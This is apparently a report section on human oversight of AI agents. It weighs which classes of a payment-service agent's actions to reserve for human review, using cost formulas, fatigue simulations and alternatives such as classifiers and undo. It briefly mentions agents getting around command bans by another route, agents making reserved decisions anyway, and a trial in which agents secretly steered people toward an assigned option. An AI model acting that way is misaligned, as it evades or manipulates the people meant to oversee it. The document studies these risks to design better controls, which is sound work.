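A reviewer can improve a decision only by seeing something that the AI missed. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) provides the broadest evidence on how often this happens, combining 370 results from 106 experiments. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone, and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of people or AI did better alone by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). In over 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after getting the AI's input, which is close to a reviewer's position.

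The result depended heavily on who was better at the task. Where people were better than the AI, the combination outperformed both, by 0.46 standard deviations. Where the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's own by 0.54. One of the experiments shows both patterns:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
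| Identifying birds in photographs | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the AI. If so, reserving a decision because it is important can lead to a worse decision when the AI already makes it better than the reviewer would.

Later evidence has mostly confirmed the average result. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the 2024 analysis found no overall effect among studies from 2022 and 2023, which raised the possibility that the problem was fading. But Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the studies. In the 171 results that allowed the comparison, the combination performed 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the human or the AI alone (0.18 to 0.52). Combinations did better where people and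 AI handled different parts of the task, but dividing the work may not be the cause, since those experiments may have differed in other ways.

There are exceptions. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), people who ordered stock with help from a language model scored about 10% higher than either the model or people without it. The model and the people without it both had recommendations from a standard ordering algorithm.

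Averages can also hide a few very good reviewers. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, studied judges who could override an algorithm's bail recommendations. When they overrode it, 90% of the judges were less accurate than the algorithm, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10% were both more accurate and fairer than the algorithm. These judges seemed to make more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked, and to overreact less to striking events.

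For the payment service, this suggests listing what engineers know that the agent does not. In the earlier example, an engineer might know that another team was moving the payment records. However, the operator could give the agent access to that team's calendar, which would take less work than having a person review every retry. Human review is more useful when the missing information is hard to give the agent, such as what a merchant said on the phone that morning.

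### A rule for choosing

An operator chooses classes of action, such as all changes to the retry rules, because it can't assess each action before deciding whether to have someone assess it. Extending the earlier test for a single check, reserving a class is worthwhile if

n × p × h × L > n × (t + w) + n × (1−p) × f × R + A

The left side is the harm that review prevents each day across n requests, with prevalence p, hit rate h and loss L as before. On the right are three costs:

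- the reviewer's time (t) and the cost of waiting (w) for each request
- wrongful refusals, which depend on the false-alarm rate (f) and the cost of refusing a harmless action (R)
- the additional harm in every other class (A) because the new requests use up some of the reviewer's attention

The loss should include what merchants lose, even if the operator never has to compensate them. The prevalence should exclude harmful actions that another safeguard would stop.

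The demand on a reviewer's attention is easy to overlook, because each class of decisions can seem worth reviewing on its own until the reviewer has hundreds of requests a day. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) similarly argues that spreading a fixed amount of human attention over every case leaves less for each one, though it does not measure the benefit of concentrating attention on fewer cases. Managers call the similar limit on how many staff they can supervise "span of control", and Tomašev and colleagues apply the term to the number of agents that one expert can oversee reliably. That number varies with the work, so an operator can't copy it from another company.

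Decisions reserved on grounds of legitimacy don't have to pass this test. The operator reserves them first, then applies the rule to whatever attention is left. If the service freezes eight accounts a day and each owner is entitled to a human decision, reviewers decide those eight cases before they review any change to the retry rules. If the reviewers can't handle all eight, the operator has to hire more reviewers or freeze fewer accounts.

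Review may also have value beyond catching today's errors if it builds skill for later. Heydari simulated a workflow in which review improves both the people and the AI. Assigning reviews according to current abilities produced better results than the best fixed schedule, and a simple priority rule kept nearly all of that gain. This supports reserving a few extra actions for practice, but only if people learn from reviewing, which remains uncertain.

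### The payments example

The payment service's agent takes 1,000 actions a day, of which one is harmful on average. Suppose the operator is choosing between two reserved sets. The broad set sends reviewers 200 requests a day and contains 95% of the harmful actions. The narrow set covers only changes to how merchants get paid. It sends 10 requests a day and contains 80% of the harmful actions.

The answer depends on the assumed hit rates of 15% for the broad set and 60% for the narrow one. These are close to the 13.6% of dangerous commands that testers refused in Anthropic's trial and the 59.6% of overreach that participants blocked in Yan's shorter experiment. The false-alarm rates, 3% and 6%, are also close to figures reported earlier. A harmful action costs $20,000, a wrongful refusal costs $200 including the delay, and a review takes 33 seconds of an engineer's time at $55 an hour.

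| Per day | Broad set | Narrow set |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 200 | 10 |
| Harmful actions among them | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Harmful actions stopped | 0.14 | 0.48 |
| Harm prevented | $2,850 | $9,600 |
| Cost of review time | $101 | $5 |
| Cost of wrongful refusals | $1,194 | $110 |
| Net benefit | $1,555 | $9,485 |

Reviewers stop about one harmful action a week with the broad set and about one every two days with the narrow set, because they give each request less attention when there are more to review. Going from the narrow set to the broad one adds 190 requests, which contain 0.15 harmful actions a day. But the share of harmful actions that reviewers catch among the original ten requests falls from 60% to 15%, which lets through 0.36 a day that they would have stopped. Even if they caught every harmful action among the new requests, the operator would be worse off than with the narrow set.

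The narrow set would lose this lead if its hit rate fell below about 18% (0.1425 ÷ 0.80) while the broad set's stayed at 15%. With false alarms still at 6%, d′ would have to fall from about 1.8 to 0.6. That is much more deskilling than the Polish colonoscopy study found. A fall of about a fifth, as in that study, would leave the narrow set's hit rate at 47%. Skill would probably fade under the broad set too, since its reviewers don't do the work by hand either. If both hit rates fell in the same proportion, the narrow set would stay ahead.

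A mistake about where the harm lies could also reverse the result. If the narrow set contained less than about 24% of the harmful actions, instead of 80%, it would stop fewer of them than the broad set would.

Keeping the reviewers competent adds about $716 a day to the cost. This assumes that engineers write five changes a day by hand, at 45 minutes each, which costs $206 in time. If one in 200 of their changes is harmful, compared with one in 1,000 of the agent's, as assumed earlier, writing these changes by hand also causes about $400 of additional harm. Two planted cases a day, which each take an hour to prepare and discuss, cost another $110.

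For the narrow set, each percentage point of hit rate is worth $160 a day, so the upkeep pays for itself if it keeps the hit rate at least 4.5 points higher than it would otherwise be. After paying for the upkeep, the operator still gains almost $8,800 a day. With the additional harm from practice, the narrow set stops fewer harmful actions overall if the hit rate falls below about 20%, up from 18%.

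### Simulations of a tiring reviewer

Much of the argument depends on the assumed fall from 60% to 15%, and two recent simulations examine the effects of such a decline. In Turan's simulation, an automated filter scores 125 actions and sends the riskier ones to a reviewer. The reviewer makes no mistakes up to a certain number of requests. After that, each additional request raises the chance of approving a dangerous action by two percentage points, up to 80%.

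| Requests before the reviewer tires | Safest share of actions to send | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through if the filter sends everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Sending every action for review is never the safest choice here, but Turan acknowledges that this result follows from the assumed decline. The percentages also don't carry over to other services. Two-thirds of the 125 actions were dangerous enough to need review, but only one in 1,000 of the payment service's actions is harmful, so the best share for it to send is probably far lower.

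Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, trained a system called FALCON to decide case by case whether an AI or a person should classify an image. It counts the images the person has already classified. The simulated person improves during a short warm-up and then gets worse. On four image collections, FALCON was 0.9 to 3.0 points more accurate than the best of four methods that ignore fatigue. On one collection, the advantage ranged from 0.8 points with a simulated person who hardly tired to 5.0 points with one who tired quickly.

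In one test, Zhang and colleagues used a decline in accuracy that an earlier study had measured in people reading mammograms, from 78% to 66% over 100 readings, but even in that test the reviewer was simulated. FALCON also responds to fatigue by giving more cases to the AI. For an agent's reserved actions, that would mean skipping human review when the reviewer is tired, so holding the request until the next morning would often be safer.

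Neither simulation measured how quickly people tire when reviewing agents. An operator could find out by planting errors early and late in reviewers' shifts and comparing the share caught at each point, then use the results to decide how many requests to send reviewers.

### Alternatives to a human veto

Before reserving a class of actions, an operator should check whether something other than a human veto would protect it better.

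| Safeguard | When it is better than a human veto | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Automated reviewer | There are many actions, and the harm is of a kind it can recognise | It may share the agent's blind spots |
| Delay with undo | The effects stay inside systems the operator controls | Nobody may notice the harm in time |
| Second independent check | The second checker has separate evidence | It costs more, and the two may copy each other |
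| Flat prohibition | The agent never needs the action | The agent may find another route |
| Suspending the service | Harm is spreading faster than people can review it, or other checks have failed | All the useful work stops too |

An automated reviewer does not tire, so it could screen all 1,000 of the payment service's actions. If it caught 89% of the harmful ones, as Anthropic's classifier did in its trial, it would stop 0.89 a day, more than human reviewers would with either reserved set. Human review of the narrow set might still be worth keeping. About 0.09 harmful actions a day would get past the classifier and reach the reviewers. If they stopped 60% of those, they would prevent about $1,050 of harm a day, at a cost of $115 in review time and wrongful refusals. But the testers in the trial refused only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed. At that rate, reviewers would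 prevent only about $90 of harm a day, less than the review would cost.

The 89% might not hold for subtler harm, such as a settings change that pays some merchants twice. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, tested the classifier on synthetic cases designed to find its weaknesses, and its miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic improved it. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. A false alarm rate of 1% produces about ten false alarms a day for the payment service and, as *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* notes, 10,000 over a million harmless actions. Sometimes a fixed rule can replace both human and AI reviewers. For example, software that rejects any transfer with the same reference number as a completed one would prevent many duplicate payments.

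Delay with undo lets the agent work but keeps its changes provisional. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* introduces YoloFS, a file system that holds an agent's changes separately until the user accepts them. In 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, the user could still reject the changes. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before and interrupted the user less. But undo can't help with a leaked password, and 17% of the incidents and attacks in the same study involved leaked secrets. The payment service could hold outgoing transfers for two hours and compare them with the bank's records before releasing them, but it couldn't take back a customer list that the agent had emailed to a stranger.

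A second check helps most when its mistakes differ from those of the first. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses of written cases, in which groups that combined doctors and AI models were more accurate than either alone because the two made systematically different errors. For large and unusual payouts, the operator could have a second engineer calculate the amount from the bank's records without seeing the agent's figure.

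A flat ban suits actions that have no legitimate uses, or so few that a person can do them by hand. Anthropic's classifier is designed never to approve a category of such actions, which includes sending secrets outside the organisation. But a ban on particular commands is easy to get around, so it is safer to withhold the access that the banned action needs. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* reviewed 290 reports, and in 77 of them the limits on an agent's built-in tools did not cover commands that the agent could run another way.

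Suspending the service is a last resort, but it can be the only option left when requests arrive faster than people can review them. Pistillo and colleagues give the example of an incident that triggers 5,000 warnings in a company whose staff review about 50 a week. Clearing the backlog at that rate would take almost two years. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends setting a maximum load for each reviewer in advance. The system has to slow down, pause its less important agents or bring in more reviewers when the load exceeds that limit. This is better than letting reviewers speed up, which would keep the service running but lower the hit rate.

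### Who should be able to change the set

Neither the agent nor a reviewer acting alone should be able to change the reserved set. People loosen controls that interrupt them. Anthropic found that 62% of Claude Code's users had bypassed permission checks or told the software not to ask again about shell commands. At the payment service, any engineer could be allowed to add a class temporarily or pause the agent, since a mistaken addition does little harm in a day or two. Removing a class should need approval from someone whose targets don't depend on speed and who has seen evidence that removal is safe. Decisions reserved on grounds of legitimacy need a different process, because evidence of accuracy isn't enough to decide whether to remove them.

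Even a long run of harmless actions may not show that review is unnecessary. With the costs assumed above, and ignoring demands on reviewers' attention, reviewing a request in the narrow set is worthwhile if more than about one in 960 is harmful. To be 95% confident that the true rate is lower, the operator would need to see nearly 2,900 actions in a row without harm. For a class with five requests a day, that would take about 19 months, and replacing the agent's model would restart the count.

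The operator also needs to know how much harm lies outside the set. Checking a random sample is too slow. In the example, 990 unreserved actions a day contain 0.2 harmful ones, so checking ten a day would turn up, on average, one harmful action about every 16 months. It is quicker to trace each known duplicate payment or lost file back to the action that caused it and record whether a reviewer had seen that action. With 60 such cases, the operator could estimate the set's share of the harm to within about 10 percentage points, though the estimate would omit harm that nobody noticed.

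Evidence about the reviewers can also justify changing the reserved set. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) argues that if human approval is a formality, the agent is more autonomous in practice than under its operator's policy. It suggests recording how long approvals take and how often reviewers edit or reject proposals, and testing reviewers with planted errors. If reviewers miss most of the planted errors even after retraining, the operator should protect that class of actions another way, because leaving it in the set creates false confidence.

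The companies that build the most capable AI face a similar choice about their own research. Pistillo and colleagues report that people there still make the most consequential decisions, such as whether to deploy a model, but that it is unclear which of these decisions the companies have committed to reserve for humans. They propose that companies disclose the list of reserved decisions, how often the responsible people override deliberately flawed proposals, and any case in which an agent made a reserved decision anyway. They cite a trial in which each person's AI agent was secretly assigned an option to favour, and people chose that option 86% of the time. A list alone would therefore reveal little about who was really deciding. The companies should also disclose how often the same people reject sound proposals.
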